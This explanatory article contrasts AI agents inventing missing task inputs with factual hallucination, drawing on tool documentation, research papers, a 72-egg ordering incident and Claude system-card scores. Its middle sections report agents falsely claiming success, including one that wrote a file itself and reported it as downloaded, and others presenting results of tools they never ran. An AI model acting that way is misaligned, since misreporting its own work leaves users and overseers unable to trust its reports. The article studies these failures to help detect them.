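# Confabulated task inputs and factual hallucination in language-model agents

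## What is the difference between inventing an input and stating a false fact?

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. An AI agent is a language model that also acts through other software, often over many steps, to search files, send messages, fill in forms and place orders. Language models sometimes present untrue statements about the world as true, which researchers call factual hallucination. Agents are also prone to making up a value that a task needs but nobody has supplied, such as an address or an amount, and carrying on with the task. The made-up value is an invented input, which some writers call a confabulated input.

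People commonly call both errors "hallucination", and both produce fluent, plausible output that has no basis. They are errors for different reasons, and most of the practical differences between them follow from this.

### A courier for Friday

Suppose a user asks an agent to "book a courier to collect a parcel from my office on Friday" without giving the office address or a time. The agent replies that it has booked the courier. In the booking, it entered 22 Station Road and 10:00, which did not come from the user or any file the agent opened.

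A developer who wants a model to use a piece of software, or tool, first writes a description of it. *Define tools*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists the description's main parts: a name, a plain-language explanation, and a schema, which is a formal list of the fields the tool accepts. The schema marks some fields as required. In the page's example, a weather tool has a required "location" field and an optional "unit" field that accepts only Celsius or Fahrenheit. To use the tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request containing the tool's name and a value for each field. These values are called arguments. Anthropic explains that when a developer supplies the tool, the developer's code, not the model, carries out the request and sends back the result.

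A courier tool might require a pickup address, a date and a time. Software can use the tool's schema to reject a call that has no address, but not to determine where an address came from. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* has an entry for invented parameters, but its fixes deal with fields that the schema does not contain and values outside a permitted list. An invented address such as "22 Station Road" passes the schema check because it is well-formed text in a field that exists.

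Developers have known for some time that models may invent missing inputs. In 2024, Anthropic's *Tool use examples* warned that a model might guess a location if someone asked "What's the weather?" without naming one. A mid-2026 version of Anthropic's *define tools* still noted that the smaller Haiku models "may infer missing parameters".

Suppose the user asks the same agent when the courier company was founded, and it answers 1987 when the correct year is 1994. This is a factual hallucination, a false claim about the world that does not affect the user's parcel.

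### Two standards of judgement

Checking the founding year requires a source outside the conversation, such as a company register or an old newspaper, and the year is right or wrong whatever the user wrote. The pickup address is checked against the conversation, the files and the records the agent retrieved. If the address appears there, or follows clearly from something there, it is grounded. Otherwise the agent invented it, even if the office turns out to be on Station Road.

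In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) develop a detector for bad tool calls. They distinguish a correct call with every argument grounded, a call to the wrong tool, and a call to the right tool with a fabricated argument. They write that factual hallucinations are checked against an external truth, while an argument is checked only against the dialogue. Even a plausible or correct guess "remains a hallucination if the user never provided it, explicitly or implicitly".

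Their procedure checks whether the user has supplied a value, and the value's truth hardly matters. A second language model plays the user. It starts with a complete goal, reveals it bit by bit, and keeps a hidden record of which details it has given. In the paper's example, the goal is a flight from Melbourne to Sydney on 26 March 2027. The simulated user opens with "I want to fly to Sydney", and the record then shows a 1 for the destination and a 0 for both the departure city and the date. If the agent asks where the trip starts and the user replies "Melbourne", the departure city changes to 1. An agent that books at this point has to fill in the date field, and any date it enters is labelled "ungrounded", even the correct one. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh don't count formatting mistakes, such as entering "tomorrow" where the tool requires a calendar date, in which the agent has the right information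 in the wrong format.

An agent can usually draw on more than its dialogue with the user. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tests agents whose tools are unreliable. Its instructions allow the model to use information from the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls, but forbid it to invent anything else, including amounts, dates and ZIP codes. They also tell the model not to copy incomplete fields from a failed lookup. By this standard, an agent that finds the office address in the user's contacts has grounded it.

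"Implicitly" is the hardest word in the definition to apply. *StateAlign* (2026), a paper on training agents to handle such gaps, uses a method that needs messages from which a value is truly missing. Its instructions for creating them are to delete the value and anything from which the assistant could work it out, such as an alias, a code or an identifying name. By this standard, a user who mentions Apple has implicitly supplied the stock symbol AAPL. In the courier request, "Friday" supplies a date to any agent that knows today's date, while "my office" supplies an address only if some record gives its location.

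Some cases are disputable. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found that their automatic labels agreed with human judgement 89% of the time, and many of the disagreements concerned what a user had implied. If a user asks an agent to "Send an email about X" and the agent writes its own subject line and text, their detector flags this as ungrounded, though they concede that a human judge might accept it. Accepting it is reasonable, since someone who asks for an email is usually asking for the wording as well. A pickup address is a much clearer case, because a user who leaves out their office address isn't asking the agent to choose one.

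Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report on the model, makes a similar distinction under different names. Factual hallucinations are made-up facts about the real world, such as fabricated citations or muddled dates. Input hallucinations concern whether the model "correctly understands its own capabilities and context". This second category is broader than invented inputs. It also includes a model claiming to have run a program when it has no tool for running one, or playing along when a user refers to an earlier conversation that never happened. As with the courier booking, these errors are identified by checking what the model had to work with, rather than facts about the wider world.

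Because grounding and correctness are separate questions, they can combine in four ways. Say the office is really at 40 Mill Lane.

| | The address is correct | The address is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | The user's contacts list the office at 40 Mill Lane. The agent copies this, and the driver finds the parcel. | The user types "14 Mill Lane" by mistake. The agent copies it faithfully, and the driver rings at the wrong door. |
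| **Ungrounded** | No message or file gives an address. The agent writes "40 Mill Lane", which happens to be right. | No message or file gives an address. The agent writes "22 Station Road", and the driver finds a dentist's surgery. |

A courier firm that judged the agent by counting failed collections would blame it for the user's typing error and give it credit for the lucky guess. An agent with 40 Mill Lane on file might well query the mismatch, but copying what the user wrote is not invention. The lucky guess deserves suspicion even though it was right, because nothing connected the address to the office. The next user who sends the same message will probably get a wrong address.

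An agent can invent an input without stating anything false. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in which a user asks an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist but forgets to name the company. The agent should ask which one before making any tool call. One agent chose Apple, looked up its symbol, correctly got AAPL, and added it. When the user then named Zeta Corp, the agent added ZETA as well and left Apple on the list. The paper calls the damage irreversible, which seems strong since the user could presumably delete the entry, but the agent had certainly acted on a choice the user never made.

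### How the errors differ in practice

One difference is who has the missing information. The founding year is on public record, so a model with more training data might know it and a model with a search engine could find it. General training would not give a model this user's office address. The pickup time may not exist yet. If the user has not thought about when the courier should come, there is no correct time for the agent to state, because the user still has to choose one.

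A missing input can also be found by comparing the tool's required fields with the conversation, as with the missing time in the courier request. The same comparison can't show that a model doesn't know the founding year, because the conversation doesn't record what the model absorbed in training. Missing inputs are not always conspicuous, though. Some of Anthropic's test prompts have an obvious gap, such as a template with a blank nobody filled in, but the *StateAlign* instructions forbid this and require the message to read as if the user simply forgot. The courier request is of this second kind, an ordinary sentence whose gap appears only when it is checked against the required fields.

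A model that cannot answer a factual question should say that it does not know, which researchers call abstention. Anthropic describes the ideal as answering correctly when confident and abstaining otherwise. But when context is missing, according to the card, the model should acknowledge the gap and ask for what it lacks. An agent that only said it did not know the address would be honest, but the parcel would not be sent. The agent should look up the address if it can, and otherwise ask the user for it.

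*AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how agents behave on everyday tasks, classifies agents' responses to the first missing fact that could change the result. An agent may ask and wait, ask while continuing to work, proceed on an assumption that it openly marks, silently leave out the part it cannot do, or treat an unsupported value as established. Only the last is an invented input. A marked assumption gives the user a chance to object, but its value depends on timing. "I've assumed 10:00, is that all right?" is useful in a draft and much less useful once the driver is on the way.

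Different people can notice each error. Anyone with a reference work can catch the wrong founding year, even a stranger who reads the sentence a year later. The invented address, 22 Station Road, looks ordinary to the courier's dispatcher. To recognise it as wrong, a person has to know where the office is and see the booking, which in practice means the user. A checker with access to the conversation can establish that the address has no source, even without knowing the right one.

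Finally, the two errors take effect at different times. A wrong year in a reply does nothing until somebody reads it and believes it, but a wrong address in a tool call takes effect when the call runs, and the user may see only a message saying that the courier is booked. Some systems ask a person for confirmation before the agent acts, which helps only if the person looks closely.

### Seventy-two eggs

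A case from November 2026 shows the limits of such a check. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reported on a screenshot posted by Matt Smith of the equity firm Rebellionaire. Smith had given an AI agent a photo of a shopping list, and the agent had filled an online cart that included four 18-egg cartons. Smith placed the order, and 72 eggs arrived.

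When Smith demanded an explanation, the agent said it could find no note of why it had chosen four. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs on the list. Smith pointed out that the list had no such line, and the agent answered that it must then have added the eggs without any reason.

Smith called this an LLM hallucination, but the agent had said nothing false about eggs. By Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's standard, the fault is that it bought eggs nobody had asked for, explicitly or implicitly. The case differs a little from the courier booking, in which a form had an empty field that needed filling, because here the agent added a whole item that no form required. The only evidence is one screenshot and the agent's own account, which was unreliable on this occasion. That is not enough to determine what went wrong inside the system, but it does show that an ungrounded purchase got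 past the one person who knew what was on the list.

### Why some authors say "confabulation"

The agent's story about the misread line closely resembles a clinical case. *Stranger than Fiction*, a 2017 article on everyday confabulation, describes Henry, a man with impaired memory from damage to the front of the brain. Henry says he has been married for four months, when it has been 30 years. Asked how he then has four children, he says they are adopted, which is untrue. The first answer is a primary confabulation, and the second is a secondary one because it defends the first against a challenge. Henry believes both answers and does not intend to deceive anyone.

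The idea of confabulation goes back to the psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff, who described it in amnesic patients in the late nineteenth century. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* recounts that in 1901 Karl Bonhoeffer distinguished spontaneous confabulation from a "momentary" kind that seems to cover an embarrassing gap in memory. Researchers now mostly speak of spontaneous and provoked confabulation, a distinction Michael Kopelman drew in 1987. *The Character of Confabulation*, a 2026 conference paper, turns this distinction into measurements for language models.

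*A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) defines confabulation as covering actions as well as statements. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist, in hospital after a ruptured aneurysm, who kept leaving therapy sessions because she believed she had patients to see. Confabulations usually sound ordinary. In the studies that Dalla Barba and La Corte review, bizarre or fantastic content made up less than 5% of them. One of their patients, MG, told a radiologist that he had come to the hospital that day to accompany a friend who was being admitted. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing, and the courier's dispatcher is in much the same position as the radiologist.

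In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) were early to raise the question of which term the field should use. A hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, and a language model producing text perceives nothing, so de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, prefer "confabulation", meaning a plausible fabrication without intent to deceive. They make an exception for a model that repeats an error from its training data, which they regard as misinformed. An agent that copies a user's mistyped address is misinformed in the same way.

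Most clinical definitions of confabulation require falsehood, but the philosopher Sven Bernecker objects in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (2017) that a confabulation, like the agent's lucky guess, can be true by accident. He gives the example of a patient who has lost access to his own biography but happens to state his age correctly when asked. Some theorists instead define confabulation as ill-grounded memory, which is close to the rule Vijayvargiya and Lokesh apply to tool calls. Bernecker thinks this definition fails too, because some genuine memories are poorly supported, and he proposes looking at causes. A genuine memory depends on what the person earlier experienced or thought, and would have been different if that had been different. On this view, the problem with the lucky "40 Mill Lane" is that the agent would have written it wherever the office was.

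De Boer and colleagues hold that the behaviour resembles human confabulation outwardly but that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. Even in people, a gap in memory does not by itself produce confabulation. According to Dalla Barba and La Corte, patients who have lost the hippocampus on both sides of the brain have profound amnesia but do not confabulate. The patients who do confabulate mostly mistake old habits for particular events.

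"Confabulation" also has a narrower technical meaning. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, like other work on measuring a model's uncertainty, uses the word for an answer that a model gives without enough knowledge and that therefore tends to change arbitrarily when the question is repeated. An agent that invented the same address, 22 Station Road, every time it received the courier request would not show this pattern.

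## Where do the two overlap, and how does one lead to the other?

Researchers first classified hallucinations in text that models write, and later extended the classifications to cover what agents do. The classifications differ on where to put an address that nobody supplied. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes hallucination as a model stating incorrect "facts" with high confidence, which covers the wrong founding year but not the courier booking. Other classifications can include the booking, but they usually group it with errors of a different kind.

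Each error can also lead to the other. An agent that makes up an input may then tell the user something false, and an agent with a false belief may enter a value based on it.

### How the classifications sort an invented input

Hallucinations are often divided into errors of factuality and errors of faithfulness. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes factuality hallucinations as conflicts with verifiable facts about the world, and faithfulness hallucinations as deviations from the user's original input. By this division, the wrong founding year is a factuality error and the invented address is a faithfulness error. But the address doesn't fit its category well, because "deviation" most naturally describes text that alters its source, such as a summary that changes a figure. The agent added "22 Station Road" without contradicting anything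 the user wrote. A model with a poor faithfulness score may be altering its sources, adding to them, or both.

Lin and colleagues' own scheme follows the stages of an agent's work: reasoning, executing actions with tools, perceiving, remembering, and communicating with other agents. They put made-up values under execution, in a class of tool-calling errors consisting of "incorrect, omitted, or fabricated parameter fillings". For the courier, that would cover miscopying an address the user had given, leaving it out, and making one up. Their example is a different mistake, in which an agent looking for tourist attractions adds a language setting that the tool does not have.

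The survey also lists incomplete requests under reasoning, as a cause of misunderstanding what the user wants. The courier booking therefore belongs under both reasoning, because the request lacked an address, and execution, because the agent filled the field anyway. Lin and colleagues come closest to describing the fault in a passage on "solvability", where they write that an agent that does not detect that its plan is incomplete may omit or fabricate a required value and wrongly treat the call as valid.

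*Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides tool hallucination into selection errors and usage errors. Selection errors are calling an unrelated or non-existent tool, or pointlessly repeating a call that has already returned the same result. Usage errors concern either format, such as a misnamed field, or content, meaning a value that the model invented instead of taking it from the user's request. Content errors are the closest match to an invented input in any of these schemes. However, an omitted required value counts as a format error, so an agent that lacks an address makes a format error if it leaves the field blank and a content error if it writes "22 Station Road". Separating these two responses to the same missing information is useful because software can detect the blank without reading the conversation.

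Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluClear*, study agents that operate software through its screens, by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. They judge an action by what the agent could know at the time. Write s for the information the agent has, π(a | s) for the probability that it takes action a, and Q(s, a) for the result it can expect on average if it takes a and then acts as well as possible. If a* is the best action available, then a is a hallucination when

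π(a | s) > π(a* | s) and Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a) > δ

where δ is a tolerance. In words, the agent prefers an action that is worse than the best one by more than the tolerance allows.

The definition gives sensible results for the courier. Asking for the address is better on average than guessing it, so a guess counts as a hallucination even when it turns out to be right. A guess that could do almost no harm falls within the tolerance, so it does not count. Oddly, if the agent cannot ask, look the address up or stop, guessing may be its best option, and then the definition does not count the guess as a hallucination.

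Jin and colleagues' eight categories are less helpful because none of them fits made-up details about the user. Four cover misreading the screen, such as seeing a button that isn't there. The other four cover ignoring an instruction, contradicting the context, faulty logic, and fabricating information because the model lacks general knowledge. They label the last of these "fact", and its wording comes closest to describing made-up user details.

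| Scheme | Where an invented address falls | What shares the category |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality and faithfulness | Faithfulness | Altering or contradicting what the user supplied |
| Lin and colleagues | Tool calling, under execution | Incorrect values, omitted values, fields the tool does not have |
| Xu and colleagues | Content, under tool usage | Other made-up values; omissions go under format |
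| Jin and colleagues | No clear category; "fact" is nearest | Errors from missing general knowledge |

A published rate of "tool hallucination" may include wrong tools, repeated calls and badly formed requests, so it can fall even if the agent invents as many addresses as before.

In *The Semantic Training Gap*, a paper on AI agents in factories, Chethan (2026) explicitly distinguishes fabricated tool parameters from factual hallucinations. Chethan's reason is that people can check a stated fact, whereas a made-up search value silently returns the wrong data.

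### Cases near the border

Xu and colleagues used a language model as a judge and gave it a rule for which values an agent may supply itself. The judge should reject a value that has to come from the user, such as a product ID or a flight number, unless it appears in the conversation. It should accept a value the agent can work out, such as a search keyword or a page number. Human annotators reviewed 50 calls that the judge had flagged for made-up values and agreed with the judge on 45. That is a good result for clear cases, but the rule is not enough for several common situations.

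An agent that enters "standard" as the service type in a courier tool has not invented the value if the tool's description gives it as the default or the user's past bookings all use it, because the value then has a source. A value that is merely typical has no such source. Ten o'clock, for example, is an ordinary time for a collection, but nothing connects it with when this user will be in. Such a value is a guess even if it is harmless, though Jin and colleagues' tolerance helps in deciding how much the guess matters.

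An inferred value is grounded when the agent's information leaves only one reasonable candidate. If the user's contacts list two offices, choosing between them is a guess, even though both addresses come from a real record. A value calculated from a source is still grounded in it. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) scores agents partly on whether the tools' output supports the values in their answers, and accepts averages, ranges and unit conversions of that output.

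When a user asks an agent to write an email, the wording is not an invented input, although Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's detector flags it. But the user has left only the wording to the agent, not the facts. If the agent writes to the user's landlord "as we agreed on 3 March", and no such date appears anywhere, it has invented an input. If there was never any agreement, the agent has also told the landlord something false, and the same phrase contains both errors.

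A disclosed assumption is not an invented input while the user can still correct it, but the disclosure may not reach everyone who receives the value. If an agent guesses a time of 10:00 and enters it in a booking form, the form has no field to mark it as a guess, so the dispatcher treats it as an instruction. An agent that books first and mentions the assumption afterwards has still invented an input.

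Suppose the parcel is going to a listed company's head office, and the agent enters from memory an address the company left two years ago. The agent has made both errors, because it got a public fact wrong and put an unsupported value into the call. Naming the company implies only its current address, much as naming Apple implies the stock symbol AAPL, so the old address is unsupported. If the agent had remembered correctly, the address would count as grounded, although looking it up would still be safer.

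A false premise in a user's request can lead to either error, depending on what the premise is about. If the user asks what year the courier company won an export prize, and it never won one, an agent that names a year has hallucinated a fact. If the user writes "use the address I sent yesterday" and there was no such message, an agent that enters an address has invented an input. In both cases the agent should challenge the premise, but evaluators do not always reward it for doing so. Gurram examined 18 runs on which a scoring program and human annotators disagreed. In four, the agent had correctly refused to cancel a calendar event that did not exist or to book a slot that was already taken. The annotators had marked these refusals wrong because their reference answers assumed the action had gone through.

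An agent may also have the right value but alter it, entering 14 Mill Lane when the user wrote 40. This is a faithfulness error but not an invented input. The user supplied the address, so the agent has nothing missing to ask about, and comparing the two addresses reveals the mistake. The difference matters for the evidence on how bad values spread, because the main experiments insert altered values of this kind instead of waiting for an agent to fill a gap by itself.

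### From an invented input to a false claim

Chethan's example comes from software for analysing production data, which ran on a simulated factory. A user asked the agent, built on Qwen3-32B, for trends in faults at the bonding station. According to Chethan, the agent had access to the right data and technical vocabulary, but it searched the database for "BOND-1" instead of the station's identifier, S4.

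The agent searched for an identifier that no station had, so the search returned no rows. The agent took this to mean that the bonding station had recorded no faults, and told the user that quality there was excellent. That week the station had the highest rate of fault reports on the line.

The database correctly returned no records for BOND-1, but the agent then wrongly applied that result to a station with a different identifier. Its final statement is a factual hallucination, false regardless of what the user typed, yet comparing it with the search result would not reveal the error. If the tool had replied "no such station" instead of returning an empty table, the agent would have had a sign that the identifier might be wrong.

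This is one incident, reported by the developer. Chethan also writes that the agent's response cited excessive curing temperatures and included a chart of failure modes, which is hard to reconcile with a report of no faults. The agent may have made those up as well, or the description may combine more than one response. But the underlying mistake was common in a controlled test in the same paper, where the model made up 43% of the identifiers it entered when the tools accepted any text.

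A tool can also return a false success in response to an invented input. Xu and colleagues describe a case in which a user wants to download a translated document but does not say which project or job it belongs to. An agent based on Llama 3.1 requests "project123", receives a reply that the tool has found it, requests "job123", and then tells the user it has retrieved both, though the user still has no document. The tool's second reply describes what a response "would typically include", which suggests that the test environment was also making up its replies. A real translation service would more likely have rejected the identifier, so such calls probably succeed less easily in practice than this case suggests.

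Xu and colleagues also estimated how often hallucinated tool calls end up in answers that look successful. Their benchmark mixes ordinary tasks with tasks that lack a value and tasks that come with unsuitable tools. The Llama 3.1 agent passed 82.6% of them by the ordinary count, and 65.3% after they subtracted the tasks whose answers relied on hallucinated calls. The 17-percentage-point gap covers every kind of tool hallucination in their scheme, so invented values account for only part of it.

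*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes an agent that has to download a file with a tool that does not work. The agent writes the contents itself, saves them as a file and reports success. The report is a false claim about the agent's own work, and the invented file stays on the user's computer, where the user or another program may later treat it as genuine.

Some agents report a tool's result without having run any tool. Across 13 models that Gurram tested, this happened in zero to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The test software caused much of this. In nearly all the cases that Gurram could trace, the model had written its request and its final answer together, and the software accepted the answer before running the request. The user then received the model's guess at the result, such as a plausible temperature for Mumbai.

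### When a false belief fills the field

The agent that sends a parcel to a company's old head office is the simplest example of the reverse process. It makes a factual error about where the company is based, then passes the wrong address as an argument in its tool call.

Lin and colleagues describe a version in which the agent's knowledge of its tools is out of date. The model's training data stays fixed while companies rename fields, change functions and withdraw services. The agent then calls a tool as it used to work and assumes that the call succeeded. This can happen even when the user has supplied everything the task needed.

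When several agents work together, one may also send another a message containing a factual error, as Lin and colleagues note. Suppose a research agent reports the company's old address and a booking agent copies it into the courier form. The booking agent did not invent the address, so checking the form against that agent's context would reveal no error, just as if the user had mistyped the address. To find the error, someone would have to trace the address back to the research agent and check it against an outside source.

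An invented input can lead to a false claim, which can then become the input for another action. For example, if a maintenance agent had read the false report on the bonding station, which resulted from an invented identifier, it might have left that station out of the week's inspections. It is hard to tell how often a false belief comes first, because an experimenter would have to establish what the model had wrong beforehand as well as what it entered.

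### How far does a bad value travel?

Whether a made-up input leads to a factual hallucination depends largely on whether the agent can see that something has gone wrong. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) distinguishes loud failures, in which the agent can read that the tool call failed, from quiet ones, in which the call succeeds but returns wrong content. A made-up value can easily cause a quiet failure, because the tool works correctly but runs the wrong request.

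Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, tested whether agents recover from a mistake. They took 200 partly completed tasks that had gone well so far, added one bad step, and let the agent continue. The bad step was a call to an irrelevant tool, a call with no values, a misnamed field, or a randomly altered value. They compared how many tasks nine models completed with and without the bad step.

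The researchers concluded that agents usually recover from a wrong tool but tend to carry on after a wrong parameter value, trusting whatever result comes back. Averaged over the nine models, an altered value lowered the completion rate by about 12 percentage points, and a wrong tool lowered it by about 5. This is probably because an irrelevant tool returns visibly off-topic results, while a call with an altered value returns a plausible answer to a slightly different question.

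The pattern is weaker than Xiong and colleagues suggest. It is clearest in the largest Qwen2.5 model they tested, which lost almost nothing from a wrong tool and 13 points from an altered value. GPT-4o lost nearly the same from both, 1.9 points from a wrong tool and 2.4 from an altered value, and the smaller Llama 3.1 model lost slightly more from the wrong tool. They write that most parameter errors lower scores by over 12 points, but only 8 of the 27 results in their table show a drop that large. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may recover better.

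Gurram's experiment better isolates the effect of a single bad value. Seven models each attempted the same tasks twice, using simulated calendar, weather and medical tools. In one run, the test software replaced one argument in the model's first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London or a date 180 days away. The model had already written its call, so it could discover the swap only from the tool's reply.

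Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the swap raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. In 286 pairs, the model was right without the swap and wrong with it, and in 157 of those it never repeated the call with the correct value. In most of the 157, the final answer also contained details that the correct data did not support, so the wrong argument had led to a false statement to the user.

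Two of the seven models seemed almost immune, but this was not a sign of robustness. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, ran no tool in 165 of its 175 runs with a swap, so there was seldom a call to corrupt. The high error rate without any swap also shows that the test software suited some models badly, because its instructions did not list the tools' fields. The 22-point rise is therefore good evidence that a wrong argument causes wrong answers, but it does not reliably indicate how large the effect would be in a well-built product.

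The scoring method also made a large difference. When Gurram had three language models judge the same pairs, the apparent effect shrank to 2.5 points. The judges compared each answer with a description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". They could not tell from this whether the temperature was right, and a fluent report based on the wrong city's weather can look much like a correct one.

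A weakness of experiments of this type is that their results don't distinguish an agent that ignored clear evidence of a fault from one that never saw any. As *SSCBench* (2026) points out, two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even though the agents had different chances to notice it. A later tool call may reveal the true value in time, too late, or not at all.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied the later step, where bad data becomes a confident answer. They gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and made a tool call fail in a chosen way. In 17.3% of the 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact, which they call fabrication. When permission was refused, the fabrication rate was 15.3%, and the agent reported the failure or gave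 no result in 78.1% of those runs. When the tool returned incomplete data with no warning, the fabrication rate was 38.3%.

That last figure covers every run assigned the partial-data fault. In a few of these runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. In 84 of the 307 runs where the fault did occur, it changed nothing, for instance because the call returned only one row. The rate among agents that received damaged data was therefore probably higher.

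Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts bad data when it first sees it and builds on it. In 91% of the runs where the tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once. Removing the agents' written reasoning raised fabrication after partial data from 38% to 52%, so writing out their reasoning seems to help agents catch some of the problems. In their data, the kind of fault matters more than the model, as they argue, but neither explains much of the variation in fabrication (about 6% and 4%, respectively).

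"Fabrication" is a misleading word for some of these answers. In one example, a tool returned only half the rows, and the agent added them up correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000. The true figure was $48,750, so the answer was false even though it was grounded in the data the agent received. The 38.3% figure therefore shows how readily agents turn bad data into confident claims, but gives little indication of how often they invent inputs.

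In one of the study's smaller experiments, Kaynar and colleagues kept the tasks and the faulty call the same and varied only what the tool returned. Misleading partial data led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, a valid but empty result in 19.8%, and an explicit denial in 16.0%. After an empty result, the agents still reached the correct answer in 55.6% of runs, so the factory agent's misreading was a minority response, though not a rare one. But every task in the study had another route to the answer, and the agents were looking for the right thing. The factory agent would not have found BOND-1 in a second database either.

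## Do models that make one error also make the other?

Each error can lead to the other, but that doesn't show that both come from one weakness. A model could often state false facts but rarely make up missing task details, or the reverse. The obvious way to find out whether the same models tend to make both errors is to test them for both.

Both errors may come from one trait, such as a general tendency to produce something plausible when the real answer is missing. If so, models that make up more facts should also make up more inputs, and a new model that makes one error less often should usually make the other less often too. If the errors have separate causes, one rate can fall while the other stays the same or rises.

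A decline in both errors from one release to the next is weak evidence that they are linked, because newer models are better at most things and even unrelated faults would probably decline together. It is more informative when one error declines and the other becomes more common, since general improvement can't explain the increase. But that difference means little if the two tests count different things, as the usual tests do.

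### Scoring a gap in knowledge and a gap in a request

Developers usually test factual recall with closed-book questions, which the model answers without a search engine. A grader marks each response as right, wrong or an abstention. Anthropic summarizes the results as a net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. This score discourages guessing, but it combines how much a model knows with what it does when it doesn't know.

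Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. The first gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. The second gets 70 right and 30 wrong, and never abstains. Both have a net score (right minus wrong) of 40, but the first makes something up on 10 of the 50 questions it fails to answer correctly (20%), while the second does so on all 30 (100%).

In a test of missing inputs, every prompt lacks something. Knowledge doesn't help, and the result is simply how often the model fills the gap. The closest factual equivalent leaves out the questions that the model got right:

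share of gaps filled = wrong / (wrong + abstained)

### Mythos Preview improves on both

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for both errors in April 2026. The factual questions came from three English-language sets and one set in 12 languages. The missing-input tests used two sets of 500 prompts. In one, a user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but the tool it needs is not connected. In the other, a template has an unfilled blank, an attachment is missing, or the user refers to a conversation that never took place. The model passes if it points out what is missing and fails if it makes something up.

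Anthropic published the results as charts. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page summarising this part of the card, gives these readings of them:

| Test | Best earlier Claude model | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 100Q-Hard (facts), correct answers | about 41% (Opus 4.6) | 60.1% |
| SimpleQA Verified (facts), correct answers | about 46% (Opus 4.6) | 70.2% |
| Missing tools, nothing made up | 61.8% (Haiku 4.5) | 84.8% |
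| Missing context, nothing made up | 80.8% (Sonnet 4.6) | 93.8% |

Mythos Preview also had the highest net scores, so the same model did best on both facts and missing inputs. A common trait would produce that result, but so would Mythos Preview's large jump in general ability.

The error rates are harder to explain by a single trait. On 100Q-Hard, Mythos Preview gave wrong answers to 27% of questions and was unsure on 12.9%, so about 68% of the questions it didn't get right were wrong answers rather than admissions of uncertainty. On the 12-language questions, it gave 12.1% wrong answers and was unsure on 55.2%, so the same rate was only about 18%. By comparison, it confabulated in 15% of cases when a tool was missing and 6% when context was missing. If factual guessing varies this much with the choice of questions, a single factual score is an unreliable basis for comparison with other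 measures.

Anthropic states in the card's text that Mythos Preview had the lowest hallucination rate in both settings. Readers questioned the chart labels because the captions describe a "hallucination rate", which makes Mythos Preview's tall bars look like the worst result. In its later card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic labels the same measure "non-hallucination rate".

A more serious problem is how Anthropic chose the prompts. It kept those on which Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate, so that the set would be hard for future models. Opus 4.6 made nothing up on only 26.0% of the missing-tools prompts, but that says little about how it behaves on ordinary requests. Any later model will look like a great advance on it. (The Mythos Preview card applies this warning to both sets of prompts, and the Opus 4.8 card only to the missing-tools set.)

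Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored well below Opus 4.6 at rejecting false premises about the world (56.7% against 76.0%) but far above it on missing tools (61.8% against 26.0%). This reversal is only weak evidence that the two weaknesses are separate, because Anthropic picked the missing-tool prompts to trip up Opus 4.6. Those prompts may also trip up models that behave similarly, such as Opus 4.5, which scored 35.1%. Haiku 4.5 may have done well mainly because it fails on different prompts.

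### Opus 4.8 abstains more

Anthropic repeated the tests for Opus 4.8 and compared it with five other Claude models. Opus 4.8 gave the fewest wrong answers on all four factual tests, mainly because it abstained when uncertain rather than because it knew more. It also scored best of the six when a tool was missing, but when context was missing it scored below Mythos Preview and slightly below its predecessor, Opus 4.7. The confidence intervals overlap, so this drop may be due to chance.

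Whether the two errors went together in these results depends on which measures are compared. Opus 4.8 gave the fewest wrong answers to factual questions and did best when tools were missing. Mythos Preview had the highest net scores on factual questions and did best when context was missing. Someone could therefore argue for a common trait by pairing measures on which the same model came first, or for separate traits by pairing measures on which different models did.

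The two input tests also rank models differently. Before Mythos Preview, Haiku 4.5 did best on missing tools and Sonnet 4.6 did best on missing context. A model can apparently recognise that it has no way to run a program and still fail to notice that a spreadsheet wasn't attached. The missing-context test is closer to the case of an agent booking a courier, because the agent has the tool but lacks the address.

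In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic calls input errors "situational hallucinations". It treats them as a problem of "self-awareness" and factual errors as a problem of "knowledge-calibration". This distinction is reasonable, but it is an interpretation that the mixed scores don't establish.

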